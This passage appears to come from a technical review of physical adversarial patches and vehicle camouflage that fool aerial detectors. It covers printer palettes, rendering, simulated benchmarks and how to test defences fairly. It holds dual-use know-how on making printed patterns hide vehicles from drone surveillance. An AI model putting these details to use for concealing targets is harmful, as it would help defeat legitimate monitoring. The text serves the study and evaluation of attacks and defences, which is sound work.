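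The warp adds no lighting, so Shrestha and colleagues add a simulated print stage that randomly varies the printed material's reflectance and gloss, as well as the illumination, at every optimisation step. The patch then has to work across many appearances, but glare still doesn't appear at the angle where the sun would cause it.

A rendered attack is a material on a 3D object, so the renderer can darken it where a tree blocks the sun, hide it behind a branch and bend it over a curved bonnet. In an ordinary 3D model, a user only has to replace the image file that colours the surface, but a scene reconstructed from soft blobs has no such file. Yuan and Zhang start from a single flat view that contains the patch, then have to insert the patch into the reconstruction so that it stays on its surface and looks stable from other viewpoints.

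| Effect | Digital composite | Flat decal | Rendered material |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shadows on the patch | Missing | Missing | Calculated |
| Glare and reflected light | Random brightness at most | Random gloss at most | Calculated, if the material data are right |
| Objects in front of the patch | Need a separate mask | Need a separate mask | Handled by the renderer |
| Perspective | Approximate | Correct on a flat surface | Correct on curved surfaces too |
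| Gradients | Yes | Yes | Only with a differentiable renderer |

The optimising program adjusts the patch using gradients, which are easy to compute through a composite or a flat warp because these only multiply, add and interpolate pixel values. Most realistic renderers do not provide gradients, so a team often designs an attack with one representation and tests it with another.

### The print stage

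Designers usually deal with printing through a non-printability score, which penalises colours that are far from a list of printable ones. In one common form, which averages over the patch as *Robustness Analysis against Adversarial Patch Attacks in Fully Unmanned Stores* (2025) does, the score is

$$\mathrm{NPS}(P) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{u}\min_{c}\,\lvert P_u - c\rvert$$

where $N$ is the number of pixels in the patch, $P_u$ the colour of pixel $u$, and $c$ a colour on the list.

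The score discourages unprintable colours but does not forbid them. Woo and Lee add it to the detector's highest objectness score with a weight of 0.01. Under the formula above, an average colour error of 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1 adds a penalty of only 0.003. The program will therefore keep colours with that error if they lower the objectness score by more than 0.003.

The list of colours is another weakness. According to Shrestha and colleagues, teams typically use a generic list instead of measuring their own printer. Shrestha and colleagues printed a 216-colour chart on the material they planned to use, scanned it, and compared each colour with the one they had requested.

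They measured the differences in CIEDE2000 units ($\Delta E_{00}$), a scale designed so that equal numbers look about equally different to a person. A difference of about 1 is barely visible when two colours lie side by side. The median error was 14.4, and one colour in twenty had an error above 24.9. Mean chroma, the average distance from neutral grey, fell from 60.1 to 32.7, so the printed colours were about 46% less vivid than the requested ones.

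The median distance from a patch colour to the nearest printable colour was 8.0 units in a patch designed with a generic palette and zero in a patch restricted to the measured colours.

A scanner has its own lamp and sensor, so this measurement describes the ink, not the colours a drone's camera would record. *TRAP* (2026), which concerns attacks on robot-control models, instead photographs a printed colour board and trains a small network to convert requested colours into photographed ones. The network accounts for the camera, but its output also includes the effect of the light in the photograph. A scan is a better starting point for a rendered attack because the renderer adds its own light, and photographed colours already include some. Neither method measures gloss.

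### The altitude limit on detail

A texel is one pixel of the patch's own image file. Shrestha and colleagues calculate how many texels lie across one pixel of the aerial image:

$$\rho = \frac{Rg}{s}$$

Here $R$ is the number of texels along one side of the patch, $g$ is the ground sample distance and $s$ is the patch width, both in metres. For a 2-metre patch with 256 texels per side and a ground sample distance of 0.056 metres, $\rho$ is about 7.17. Each image pixel then covers about 51 texels, and the camera records only their average.

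The ground sample distances in GeoPatchCity range from 0.028 to 0.254 metres, so $\rho$ ranges from 3.6 to 32.5 for the same patch. Doubling $R$ doubles $\rho$, so only a wider patch or a smaller ground sample distance preserves more of the design in the image.

Shrestha and colleagues blur the patch according to $\rho$ before they add it to the image, so the program gains nothing from detail that the camera would lose. Without this step, software that picks a single texel for each pixel would turn a fine black-and-white checkerboard into scattered black and white pixels, whereas a real camera would record an even grey. An attack could then succeed in simulation because of this sampling error.

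Sampling also affects how well a program can design the patch. Suppose a renderer colours each pixel by interpolating between the four nearest texels. If a patch of 256 × 256 texels covers only 36 × 36 pixels, the renderer uses at most 8% of the texels, and the rest receive no gradient. *Physical Adversarial Camouflage through Gradient Calibration and Regularization* (2025) points out that the sampled texels also change with distance, which makes the updates inconsistent. To correct this, its method spreads each gradient to neighbouring texels.

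### Generic and measured palettes

To test how the palette affects an attack, Shrestha and colleagues designed two kinds of 2-metre patch. The patches shared all 17 recorded optimisation settings and differed only in their colours. The generic palette came from an evenly spaced grid of red, green and blue values, and the measured palette came from the printed chart. They optimised each kind three times with different random seeds.

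They tested the patches in simulation on four detectors and on several segmentation models, which label every pixel instead of drawing boxes. A closed-set segmentation model has a fixed list of classes, while an open-vocabulary model accepts a written description such as "a car". The table shows the mean attack success rates. A difference counts as clear if the results from the three runs with one palette do not overlap with those from the other.

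| Model | Generic palette | Measured palette | Clear difference? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Closed-set segmentation** | | | |
| DeepLabv3-R101 | 0.655 | 0.775 | Yes |
| SegFormer-B0 | 0.106 | 0.147 | Yes |
| SegFormer-B2 | 0.012 | 0.017 | Yes |
| FCN-R50 | 0.187 | 0.213 | No |
| UPerNet-ConvNeXt-T | 0.050 | 0.060 | No |
| UPerNet-Swin-T | 0.037 | 0.035 | No |
| **Open-vocabulary segmentation** | | | |
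| CLIPSeg, "a car" | 0.553 | 0.434 | Yes |
| CLIPSeg, "a parked car" | 0.536 | 0.414 | Yes |
| **Detection** | | | |
| FCOS | 0.066 | 0.056 | Yes |
| YOLOv8n | 0.062 | 0.044 | Yes |
| Faster R-CNN | 0.034 | 0.027 | Barely |
| RetinaNet | 0.054 | 0.051 | No |

The measured palette strengthened the attack on three of the six closed-set models and weakened it on the open-vocabulary model and two of the four detectors. After a single optimisation run, it had seemed better on all six closed-set models, so results from one run can be misleading.

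With only three runs each, the two sets of results would not overlap at all about one time in ten even if the palette made no difference, so roughly one of the 12 rows would show this by chance. Seven rows do, but the rows are not independent, because every model was tested on the same six patches. The largest gain also calls for caution, because DeepLabv3-R101 found only 27% of the vehicles in the clean images.

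For aerial detection, the differences are very small. No detector failed on more than 7% of the vehicles with either palette, and an unoptimised marking of the same size accounts for many of those failures.

The comparison also leaves out the effect of printing the generic patches, which in simulation kept colours that the printer cannot produce. To estimate how they would perform on a real car, a team would have to replace each colour with its printed equivalent and run the models again.

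Shrestha and colleagues considered a simple explanation for the gains. A printable palette is duller and may contain fewer colours, so the program might concentrate on broad shapes that survive the view from above. They tested this idea with 11 further patches against SegFormer-B0:

| What they varied | Values | Attack success rates |
|---|---|---|
| Mean chroma, with eight colours | 16.4, 32.8, 47.7, 58.6 | 0.103, 0.151, 0.146, 0.142 |
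| Number of colours, with similar chroma | 3, 5, 8, 16, 32 | 0.110, 0.119, 0.151, 0.107, 0.126 |
| Hue, with the rest nearly unchanged | Three random palettes | 0.035, 0.113, 0.136 |

The measured palette has eight colours and a chroma of 32.8. More vivid palettes did about equally well, including one more vivid than the generic palette. Results showed no trend with the number of colours. The standard deviation between repeated runs was about 0.018, so most of these differences are too small to interpret. Neither colour strength nor the number of colours explains the gain on this model.

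The three random palettes differed much more, with success rates from 3.5% to 13.6%, although they had the same number of colours and similar lightness and chroma. This weakens the main comparison, because the measured palette may have done well through a lucky choice of hues and not because it was printable. Testing this would require many more random palettes, each with several runs. Until then, a test team cannot rely on a palette's general statistics and should use the colours of the printer that will make the patch.

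Other constraints can matter more than the choice between two palettes. In a separate test with a 1.2-metre patch, Shrestha and colleagues limited the patch's fine detail, abrupt colour changes and palette, and required it to resemble an ordinary cargo marking. The attack's success rate against SegFormer-B0 fell from 4.2% to 0.1%. A simulation that omits these constraints would overstate how well a printed patch would work.

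### Camouflage over a whole vehicle

Representing a roof decal in the virtual scene requires only one flat surface and its position, whereas camouflage over a whole vehicle requires a 3D model of the right shape, a map that links each point of the flat pattern to a point on the bodywork, the vehicle's position relative to the camera, and the lighting.

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Universal Physical Adversarial Attacks*, take the position and light for each image from the driving simulator CARLA, then render the camouflaged vehicle separately and paste it back into the image. Their renderer is differentiable. It softens edges, blends overlapping surfaces and interpolates between neighbouring texels so that gradients can pass through, whereas an ordinary renderer switches abruptly from one surface to another.

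Curved bodywork causes a further problem, because a flat pattern can stretch or shrink when wrapped around a car. *Crafting Physical Adversarial Examples by Combining Differentiable and Physically Based Renders* (Liu, Yan and colleagues, 2025) reduces this distortion by adjusting the map between pattern and vehicle before optimisation. It also combines two renderers in the same image, a differentiable one for the camouflaged parts and a physically based one for the rest of the vehicle and its surroundings. This makes the image more realistic overall, but the camouflage still has the differentiable renderer's simplified lighting.

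The results of Yeghiazaryan and colleagues show how much the renderer can matter for overhead images. Besides the test in Blender, they tested their camouflage in PyTorch3D, the renderer they had used to optimise it. Some versions could use any colours. More practical versions used five fixed colours in blocks about 15 centimetres wide, which a person could apply as stickers. The team measured the share of detected cars that the camouflage hid, minus the cars that became detectable only with the camouflage:

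| Camouflage | PyTorch3D | Blender Cycles |
|---|---|---|
| Any colours, optimised | 95.8% | 70.0% |
| Any colours, random | 0.9% | 16.3% |
| Five fixed colours in blocks, optimised | 35.7% | 55.9% |
| Five fixed colours in blocks, random | 3.2% | 20.2% |

The random patterns are a useful control. With any colours allowed, optimisation improved the result over a random pattern by about 95 percentage points in PyTorch3D, but by only 54 in Blender. With five fixed colours, the improvement was 33 points in PyTorch3D and 36 in Blender. The five-colour camouflage was weaker, but it kept its full advantage over a random pattern in Blender.

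This may be because the unrestricted patterns contained extremely saturated colours, whose effect may have depended on PyTorch3D's simplified lighting. The two tests also used different background images, so the renderer may not be the only cause.

Image-editing software can produce camouflage without a 3D model. *In-the-Wild Camouflage Attack on Vehicle Detectors through Controllable Image Editing* (2026) does this for single photographs, including aerial ones, but does not model shape, material or changes of viewpoint. An edited photograph can show that a certain look fools a detector from one position, but it does not define a pattern that a person could print and wrap around the car. A digital twin therefore cannot use it to render the camouflaged car from other positions.

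### Patches on the ground beside the target

An attack can also change the target's surroundings instead of the target. Woo and Lee placed three printed strips, each about 3.2 metres long and 20 centimetres wide, around a car. In another test, they used only the two side strips. Lian and colleagues surrounded an aircraft with a patterned background patch. They cut the aircraft's shape out of the patch and optimised only the pixels outside it.

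For these attacks, the scene model has to include the ground as well as the target. It also has to include the target's height and outline, because these determine which parts of the patch are in shadow or out of sight. If the sun is 45 degrees above the horizon, a car 1.5 metres tall casts a shadow up to 1.5 metres long. The shadow can completely cover a 20-centimetre strip next to the car, while a composite would show the strip at full brightness.

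Viewing angle has a similar effect. Such a car hides the first 1.5 metres of ground behind it from a camera looking down at 45 degrees. Even from directly overhead, a 20-centimetre strip is only 3.6 pixels wide at a ground sample distance of 0.056 metres. These effects may help explain why Woo and Lee's strips worked best in digital images but the roof patch worked best outdoors.

The model should also include the neighbouring cars, because they limit the room for strips, and the texture of the ground, because a sheet may not lie flat on gravel or grass.

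### Matching digital and physical appearance

Even with printable colours and the right geometry, a digitally pasted patch can look different from the printed sheet in the same place. Biton, Shams and colleagues (2025) compared the two in *Towards an End-to-End (E2E) Adversarial Learning and Application in the Physical World*, using five kinds of object, including a car and a cup, with the camera half a metre away. The average confidence of two detectors was 0.97 without a patch, 0.66 with a pasted patch and 0.90 with the same patch printed. The printed patches therefore lowered confidence by less than a quarter as much as the pasted ones.

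Biton and colleagues blame colour errors and noise, and report that 99% of pixels differed between the digital and printed patches. This figure is a poor guide to the size of the errors, because 78% of pixels also differed between photographs of an unchanged scene taken 30 seconds apart. To solve the problem, they repeatedly project the patch onto the real object, photograph it and update it. This avoids simulating a printer, but it requires the real object, so it cannot replace a virtual trial.

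Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Digital-to-Physical Visual Consistency Optimization for Adversarial Patch Generation in Remote Sensing Scenes*, paste a patch into aerial images and use a neural network to adjust its colours to the surrounding image. This adjustment can match the general tone of a photograph, but it does not calculate where the edge of a shadow crosses the patch. They optimise the patch on the adjusted composites, then attach it as a material in six 3D scenes, render each scene again in Blender and run the detector on the result. The final test therefore includes shadows and perspective that the composites lacked, although it remains a simulation.

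More accurate colours may not be enough to represent a printed patch in a virtual scene. *Breaking the Illusion* (2024) found that a printed patch looked less saturated in photographs than the original file. In its digital tests, however, a simple imitation of the printed patch worked about as well as the original, which did not match its results with real prints. Something other than the average colour must have contributed to the difference.

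Some newer methods therefore simulate more of the scene during optimisation. *AdvReal* (2025) combines flat composites with rendered 3D people, adjusts brightness and contrast, and models folds in clothing. In physical tests against the detector YOLOv12, its patches had an average success rate of 70%, compared with 22% for an earlier method, T-SEA. This comparison does not isolate the effect of better appearance matching, because AdvReal changes several things at once. The tests also involved pedestrians seen from the ground, and modelling folds in cloth is irrelevant to a rigid car roof.

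*Fully Covered Adversarial Camouflage Against Remote Sensing Detection* (2025) is closer to what an aerial test needs. Its differentiable renderer simulates light from the whole surroundings, surface reflectance and scattering in the air, and the method trains the camouflage at several distances to suit a moving drone. The relightable reconstructions of Lou and colleagues also separate surface colour from light. *VFACamou* (2026), which designs clothing to hide people from drones, estimates the light and main colours of the background, but does so to make the pattern blend in for human observers. A pattern can blend in well even if the simulation does not accurately predict how it will look in print.

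## Measuring attacks and defences in simulation

With a simulator, a tester can compare three versions of the same frame: one with a bare car roof, one with an ordinary marking on the roof, and one with an adversarial patch of the same size. The frames are otherwise identical, which outdoor tests can't quite achieve, so any difference in the detector's output comes from what is on the roof.

The ordinary marking is the size-matched control. It shows how often the detector fails simply because something covers part of the roof. Subtracting that rate gives the net attack success:

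$$\text{net} = \mathrm{ASR}_{attack} - \mathrm{ASR}_{control}$$

The attack success rates (ASR) for the patch and the control count only vehicles that the detector finds in the clean frame. If a detector finds 1,000 cars in clean frames, then misses 80 of them with the patch and 50 with the control, the rates are 0.08 and 0.05. The net attack success is the difference, 0.03.

Matched frames also allow a car-by-car comparison. If the detector misses 45 cars in both versions, it misses another 35 only with the patch and 5 only with the control. If it misses just 20 in both, it misses another 60 only with the patch and 30 only with the control. The net effect is 0.03 either way, but in the second case many cars are so close to the detection threshold that almost any change to the roof can determine whether they are detected.

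### PADetBench

*PADetBench* (Lian, Pan and colleagues, 2024) is the largest comparison of this kind, covering 23 physical attacks and 48 detectors. It applied each attack to 3D objects in the driving simulator CARLA and rendered them under matched conditions. The main tests use 7,200 images per attack, one for each combination of 3 objects, 10 kinds of weather, 2 camera elevation angles, 8 compass directions, 5 distances and 3 locations.

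The team ran 8,256 evaluations, each testing one detector on one set of images. About 6,900 use sets of 100 images that vary a single condition, such as the weather or the distance.

PADetBench defines attack success differently from the object-by-object rate above:

$$\mathrm{ASR} = 1 - \frac{M_{attack}}{M_{clean}}$$

Here $M$ is a score for the whole image set, usually the average recall at an IoU of 0.5. The result is negative if the detector finds more objects with the attack than without it, which happened with some attacks on person detection.

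The benchmark also includes vehicles covered in random noise as a control. The table shows average recall for some of the detectors. ACTIVE, one of the strongest attacks, covers the whole vehicle in camouflage.

| Detector | Clean | Random noise | ACTIVE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 0.846 | 0.479 | 0.268 |
| DETR | 0.746 | 0.328 | 0.232 |
| ATSS | 0.973 | 0.808 | 0.518 |
| YOLOv8 | 0.975 | 0.919 | 0.903 |
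| YOLOv5 | 0.975 | 0.979 | 0.967 |

ACTIVE has a success rate of 68% against Faster R-CNN under PADetBench's formula. Random noise reaches 43%, so optimisation accounts for only 25 percentage points. For DETR, the noise alone causes about four fifths of the loss in recall.

Neither pattern has much effect on the YOLO detectors. Lian and colleagues suggest that attack methods have fallen behind detectors. They also found that attacks on vehicle detection, which often take 3D shape into account, cut average recall by up to 50%, while attacks on person detection cut it by less than 20%.

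The choice of metric can change the conclusion about an attack. ACTIVE reduces the recall of the detector DAB-DETR only from 0.980 to 0.928, a success rate of 5%, but reduces its mAP from 0.838 to 0.194, a success rate of 77%. The likely reason is that recall also counts boxes with very low confidence, which a working system would discard. Lian and colleagues prefer recall because it directly measures the share of objects found, but recall needs a realistic confidence threshold when an attack works by lowering confidence.

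Averaging results over many conditions can also hide the conditions in which an attack works. When the team left out rain, snow, fog, night and long distances, several attacks became notably more effective against YOLOv7. Some attacks in the benchmark also differ from their original versions. Patches designed for the front of an object did poorly from other directions, so the team spread them over the whole surface.

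PADetBench provides only limited evidence about aerial detection. It has two elevation angles, compared with twelve nadir angles in GeoPatchCity, the simulated city of Shrestha and colleagues. Its detectors were trained on COCO's everyday photographs, not overhead images. *EVD4UAV* (2024) is closer to the aerial task. It contains real drone images labelled with altitudes of 50, 70 and 90 metres, and its top-down views show vehicle roofs clearly. PADetBench's main advantage is that it can vary the weather and the sun, which is impossible with existing photographs.

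### Attack rates in GeoPatchCity

For every model they attacked, Shrestha and colleagues report a control that uses an ordinary cargo marking of the same width and in the same position as the patch. The table shows one run of the patch restricted to measured printer colours. Some differences are off by 0.001 because of rounding.

| Model | Task | Patch | Control | Net |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FCOS | Detection | 0.053 | 0.049 | 0.004 |
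| YOLOv8n | Detection | 0.041 | 0.037 | 0.005 |
| RetinaNet | Detection | 0.051 | 0.034 | 0.017 |
| Faster R-CNN | Detection | 0.029 | 0.011 | 0.018 |
| SegFormer-B0 | Segmentation | 0.127 | 0.001 | 0.127 |
| FCN-R50 | Segmentation | 0.193 | 0.012 | 0.181 |
| DeepLabv3-R101 | Segmentation | 0.768 | 0.173 | 0.596 |

The patch made FCOS miss 5.3% of the vehicles it had found in clean frames, but the cargo marking used as a control made it miss 4.9%, so the optimised pattern accounts for only 0.4 percentage points. Without the control, a reader would overestimate the pattern's effect thirteenfold. The patch with the generic palette had a net attack success of at most 0.026 on any of the four detectors.

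DeepLabv3 and FCN-R50 lost a similar share of the full test set to the optimised pattern, although their net attack success rates differ by a factor of more than three. DeepLabv3, a segmentation model, had a net rate of 0.596, but it found the vehicle in only 678 of the 2,534 clean views, so this rate corresponds to about 404 views, or 16% of the total. FCN-R50 had a net rate of 0.181 and found the vehicle in at least 85% of the views, so its rate also corresponds to about 15 or 16% of the total.

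The result also depends on the choice of control. The cargo marking had a success rate of 0.001 against SegFormer-B0, but a plain grey square of the same size reached 0.082. Using the grey square as the control would reduce the patch's net attack success from 0.127 to 0.045. A vehicle marking can also help a model by making a plain surface look more like part of a vehicle. On the box truck, the unoptimised marking improved the overlap between the predicted and true outlines in 98% of the views that SegFormer-B0 had segmented well enough to count. Testing with several controls would show how much of the net attack success comes from this kind of effect.

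Attacks that prevented detection usually succeeded by a small margin. In a sample of successful attacks on RetinaNet, the detector's confidence for the vehicle fell from between 0.57 and 0.90 to between 0.42 and 0.49. All of these attacks would have failed with a detection threshold of 0.4 instead of 0.5. A simulation can save every confidence score, so testers can calculate the success rate at any threshold without rendering the images again.

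The attack also has to use one fixed pattern for all frames, because a printed patch cannot change as the drone moves. Shrestha and colleagues tested how much this requirement matters, using 24 views from almost directly overhead and the model SegFormer-B0:

| Patch | Attack success rate | Vehicle pixels lost outside the patch |
|---|---|---|
| One printable patch for all views | 0.417 | 3.0% |
| One patch for all views, any colours | 0.583 | 6.5% |
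| A new printable patch for each view | 1.000 | 26.2% |
| A new patch for each view, any colours | 1.000 | 47.0% |

Patches designed for a single view always succeeded. Such a test can show that a model has a weakness, but it greatly overstates what one printed patch could do. A fair simulation therefore needs to test the patch on frames not used to design it, and preferably on other vehicles too.

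### What three vehicles can establish

GeoPatchCity's 2,534 test views show only three vehicles, a box truck and two pickups. If a patch works on one view of the box truck, it will probably also work on the next, because the roof, paint and background are nearly the same. Rendering another thousand views of this truck would provide little evidence about other trucks.

A standard formula estimates how many independent observations such a dataset is worth:

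$$n_{eff} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)r}$$

Here $n$ is the number of views, $m$ the number of views per vehicle, and $r$ the correlation between results for the same vehicle. GeoPatchCity averages about 845 views per vehicle. If the correlation is only 0.1, its 2,534 views provide about as much information as 30 independent ones.

Shrestha and colleagues account for this by bootstrapping over vehicles. They repeatedly pick three vehicles at random from the three in the test set, putting each one back before the next pick, and use the spread of the recalculated results as a margin of error. The most resistant vehicle is picked all three times in one of the 27 possible outcomes, or 3.7% of the time. Because a 95% interval cuts off only the lowest 2.5% of results, its lower end is the result for that vehicle alone. The interval can therefore exclude zero only if the attack works on each of the three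 vehicles separately.

Three vehicles are enough to show that an effect is not limited to one vehicle model, but too few to estimate how much it varies across vehicles on a real street. If the interval includes zero, the patch may still have an effect that the test could not detect.

The test set also contains no ordinary passenger cars, because the team used the hatchbacks, sports cars, SUVs and truck cab to design the patches. It is therefore a demanding test of whether a patch works on new vehicle shapes, but it gives a poor estimate of how well the patch would hide a typical car.

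In a simulator, adding vehicles takes only modelling and rendering time. With ten test vehicles, the chance of drawing the most resistant one every time would be one in ten billion, and a single vehicle would no longer determine the margin of error.

### Armory's overhead tests

Defences against patches have a longer history of simulated testing. The evaluation toolkit Armory includes overhead images from CARLA. The table shows the mAP on the 20 development-set images, as listed in Armory's *CARLA Object Detection Baseline Evaluations*. Each cell gives the score on clean images, then the score under attack. Adversarial Patch and Robust DPatch are two methods of optimising a patch.

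| Input and attack | No defence | With defence |
|---|---|---|
| Colour, Adversarial Patch | 0.65 → 0.05 | Not available |
| Colour, Robust DPatch | 0.65 → 0.43 | 0.59 → 0.40 |
| Colour and depth, Adversarial Patch | 0.66 → 0.14 | 0.70 → 0.16 |
| Colour and depth, Robust DPatch | 0.66 → 0.59 | 0.70 → 0.61 |

The defence for the colour detector compresses each image with JPEG before detection. The defended detector scored slightly lower than the undefended one against Robust DPatch. Twenty images are enough to show a drop from 0.65 to 0.05, but a difference of 0.03 between two detectors may be due to chance.

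Adding depth information helped somewhat, although the attack on this detector could also change the depth readings by up to 3 metres, which a flat printed sheet could not do. On a separate test set of 15 images, with depth changes limited to 3 centimetres, Adversarial Patch still reduced the mAP from 0.58 to 0.19, so depth information did not prevent a strong attack through the colour image.

Armory does not name the defence for the detector that uses colour and depth. It is probably not the same JPEG compression, because Armory could not run Adversarial Patch against that compression but did run it against this defence. The defence raised the score by 0.04 on clean images and by only 0.02 under Adversarial Patch, so most of its apparent benefit has little to do with resisting the attack.

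A patch can lower mAP by causing false detections, even if it hides few objects. In later Armory results for CARLA images, one attack with Robust DPatch cut mAP from 0.74 to 0.32, but the detector still found 78% of the objects, compared with 80% before. False boxes rose from 3.6 to 30.3 per image. That many false alarms would be a serious failure for an operator, but would call for a different response from a missed vehicle.

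### A fair test of a defence

A test of a defence should measure both missed objects and false alarms in clean, control and attacked images, with and without the defence. Armory's overhead results for JPEG compression and Robust DPatch fill in most of this table:

| Image | Missed, no defence | Missed, JPEG | False boxes per image, no defence | False boxes per image, JPEG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 29% | 43% | 3.1 | 1.7 |
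| Size-matched control | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported |
| Robust DPatch | 40% | 52% | 16.9 | 9.0 |

The attack raised the share of missed objects by 11 percentage points without the compression defence and by 9 with it. But the defended detector missed more objects in clean images than the undefended one missed under attack, so users would miss more objects on every flight, even if nobody ever attacked them. Compression did nearly halve the number of false boxes, so it might still suit a user whose main problem is false alarms.

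Comparing attack success rates alone can hide a defence's harm to detection in clean images. The rate counts only objects that the detector finds in those images, so a defence that makes the detector miss difficult objects leaves an easier set for the attack test. Testers can avoid this problem by also reporting the share of all objects that the detector misses.

The control matters in a test of a defence for the same reason as in a test of an attack. Suppose a defence finds the patch, paints over it and reduces the raw attack success rate against FCOS from 0.053 to 0.010. Most of this fivefold improvement would come from removing an ordinary object from the roof, because the optimised pattern accounted for only 0.004 of the original rate. Shrestha and colleagues give the same warning, although they did not test any defence.

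A defence could also use a second detector to look for patches and alert a person when it finds one, without trying to recover the vehicle that the first detector missed. The false-alarm test has to include ordinary roof markings, solar panels and sunroofs, because a system that reports every unusual roof would be of little use.

Finally, the attacker has to know about the defence. In *grey-box* testing, the tester designs the attack against the undefended model and then applies it to the defended one. Armory's *Scenarios* describes such a test on a model that classifies whole scenes in overhead images. Faint noise spread over the image reduced accuracy from 93% to 6%. With JPEG compression as the defence, accuracy under the same noise was 40%. The noise had not been designed to survive compression, so the defence may be weaker than this improvement suggests. Against a patch, accuracy was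 23% without compression and 21% with it, so the defence did not help even in this easy test.

### When a failed attack looks like robustness

A patch against a defended detector can be hard to design for reasons unrelated to security. JPEG compression, for example, divides the image's frequency components by fixed step sizes and rounds the results to whole numbers. A tiny change to a patch usually leaves the rounded numbers unchanged, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere and the optimiser cannot use it to find changes that would improve the patch.

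Armory has no result for Adversarial Patch against the compressed colour images because the method needs gradients through the whole system, and Armory's version of JPEG compression doesn't provide them. The missing result is for the stronger of the two attacks. Attackers can still run the real compression but calculate gradients through a smooth approximation, or use a search method that needs only the detector's outputs, so a defence remains largely untested if it has been tested only against attacks whose optimisation was blocked.

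Shrestha and colleagues found a similar problem in a model without a defence. They attacked two segmentation models that shared a decoder, the part that turns image features into labels. To extract the features, one model used ConvNeXt, a convolutional network, and the other used Swin-T, a transformer that relates parts of the image to one another within small windows. When the researchers had full knowledge of each model, their patch had a net attack success of 0.115 on the ConvNeXt model but only 0.002 on the Swin-T model.

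The optimisation had failed, so those two numbers are not evidence that the transformer's design protects against patches. The attack loss, which should fall as the patch improves, had risen by 8% over 3,000 steps. Another sign of the failure was that a patch designed against two different models had a net of 0.036 on Swin-T, much better than the patch designed with full knowledge of Swin-T.

Part of the problem lay in how the program measured progress. It tried to lower the probability $p$ that the model assigned to "vehicle" at each pixel. The model calculates this probability from a raw score $z$, and a small change in $z$ changes $p$ in proportion to

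$$\frac{dp}{dz} = p(1-p)$$

This slope is 0.25 when the model is undecided and almost zero when it is certain. For a typical vehicle pixel outside the patch, $z$ was 4.6 on SegFormer-B0, which gives a slope of about 0.01. On Swin-T it was 8.2, which gives about 0.0003. The program therefore received almost no guidance from the pixels the model was most confident about.

The team changed the objective so that the program lowered $z$ directly, and also changed how it chose a printable colour for each part of the patch. Net attack success rose from 0.002 to 0.056 on Swin-T and from 0.115 to 0.152 on ConvNeXt. Because the team made both changes together, the results do not show how much each contributed. Swin-T still seems harder to attack, but the comparison uses only one run per model.

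The same checks are useful for any defence that appears to work. The attack loss should fall during optimisation, and an attack with full knowledge should do at least as well as one designed against another model. An attack on a single frame with no limits on colour should nearly always succeed. If it doesn't, the tester should look for an optimisation problem before crediting the defence.

### How testers have attacked aerial defences

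How a tester adds the attack to the image also affects how well a defence performs, because many defences look for signs of an attack that would look different in a real scene. Local gradient smoothing, for instance, searches for areas with unusually strong fine detail and blurs them, so it can easily find a patch pasted at full sharpness. The patches in GeoPatchCity have already lost the detail that a camera could not record. Shrestha and colleagues therefore expect this defence to have more difficulty finding them, but they have not tested it.

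Armory's tests on xView, a set of real satellite photographs, use digitally inserted patches. JPEG compression, used as a defence, lowered the mean average precision (mAP) on clean images from 0.284 to 0.232. Under one attack with a patch 75 pixels wide, it raised the mAP from 0.071 to 0.094. Under Robust DPatch at the same size, it lowered the mAP from 0.184 to 0.146. Whether the defence helped therefore depended on the attack, and neither test used printed patches or simulated light.

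HEART's *How To Apply JPEG Compression Defense* demonstrates the same method on drone images from VisDrone. The attack in this guide edits pixels directly, so it represents an attacker with access to the image file rather than one with a printed sheet. The guide also warns that a defended model can still be vulnerable.

Other Armory image sets come closer to a rendered attack. Each scene contains a green screen and comes with lighting information, so software can insert any patch and match its colours to the scene. This suits defence testing because the tester can design a new patch for each defence, whereas the pattern in a photograph of a printed patch is fixed before the defence exists. Armory's APRICOT set consists of such photographs, but its patches are designed to make a detector report an object that isn't there, and its scenes are not aerial. JPEG compression reduced the detector's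 score for these false objects from 5.70% to 4.59%, but it also reduced the score for real objects from 8.76% to 7.83%.

Shrestha and colleagues list further types of defence, including filling in suspicious areas of the image and methods with a mathematical guarantee. They also cite a defence for drones by Pathak and colleagues that does not depend on a particular detector. To compare these defences, a digital twin would need to run each one on the same rendered frames and let the attacker redesign the patch to counter each defence.

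### From single frames to whole flights

A drone records many frames of the same car, so an attack's success rate on single frames does not show how likely the car is to stay hidden throughout. Suppose an attack hides a car in 70% of frames. If frames were independent, the chance of missing the car in all ten frames of a recording would be 0.7¹⁰, or about 3%. If the same conditions decided the outcome in every frame, it would be 70%. For real frames, the chance is somewhere between these two values.

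The rule for raising an alarm matters just as much. Many systems ignore isolated detections to avoid false alarms. If the system in this example reports a car only after three detections in a row, and the frames are independent, the same patch will hide the car from the same detector about 84% of the time instead of 3%.

Armory has tested two kinds of tracking in simulated video. In one, a program follows a single pedestrian, and the attacker has to use the same patch in every frame. Over 20 videos, the attack reduced the average overlap between the predicted and true boxes from 0.59 to 0.18. Compressing the video reduced the overlap without an attack to 0.50 and left the overlap under attack at 0.18.

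The other scenario, in Armory's *CARLA MOT Baseline Evaluations*, involves several objects at once. Its overall score, HOTA, combines how well the system detects objects with how well it keeps their identities apart:

| | Detection | Identity | HOTA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.49 | 0.62 | 0.55 |
| Adversarial Patch | 0.18 | 0.57 | 0.32 |
| Robust DPatch | 0.39 | 0.59 | 0.48 |
| Clean, with defence | 0.34 | 0.53 | 0.42 |
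| Robust DPatch, with defence | 0.24 | 0.51 | 0.34 |

Adversarial Patch mainly harmed detection, and the system tracked the objects it still found almost as well as before. The detection failures therefore persisted enough to affect tracking. The defence again did more harm than the weaker attack, Robust DPatch. The defended system had a HOTA of 0.42 on clean video, while the undefended system had 0.48 under Robust DPatch. These results are a reason not to rely on tracking to repair single-frame failures, but they are not a test of a drone flight.

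GeoPatchCity contains individual views instead of video, but its exact camera positions make it possible to estimate what would happen during a flight. The table shows how the attack success rate on SegFormer-B0 changed with viewpoint. The altitude results include only views from almost directly overhead.

| Nadir angle | Success rate | Altitude | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–10° | 0.289 | 19–30 m | 0.691 |
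| 10–20° | 0.226 | 30–40 m | 0.182 |
| 20–30° | 0.172 | 40–50 m | 0.067 |
| 30–40° | 0.074 | 50–63 m | 0.036 |
| 40–50° | 0.040 | | |
| 50–60° | 0.009 | | |
| 60–70° | 0.000 | | |

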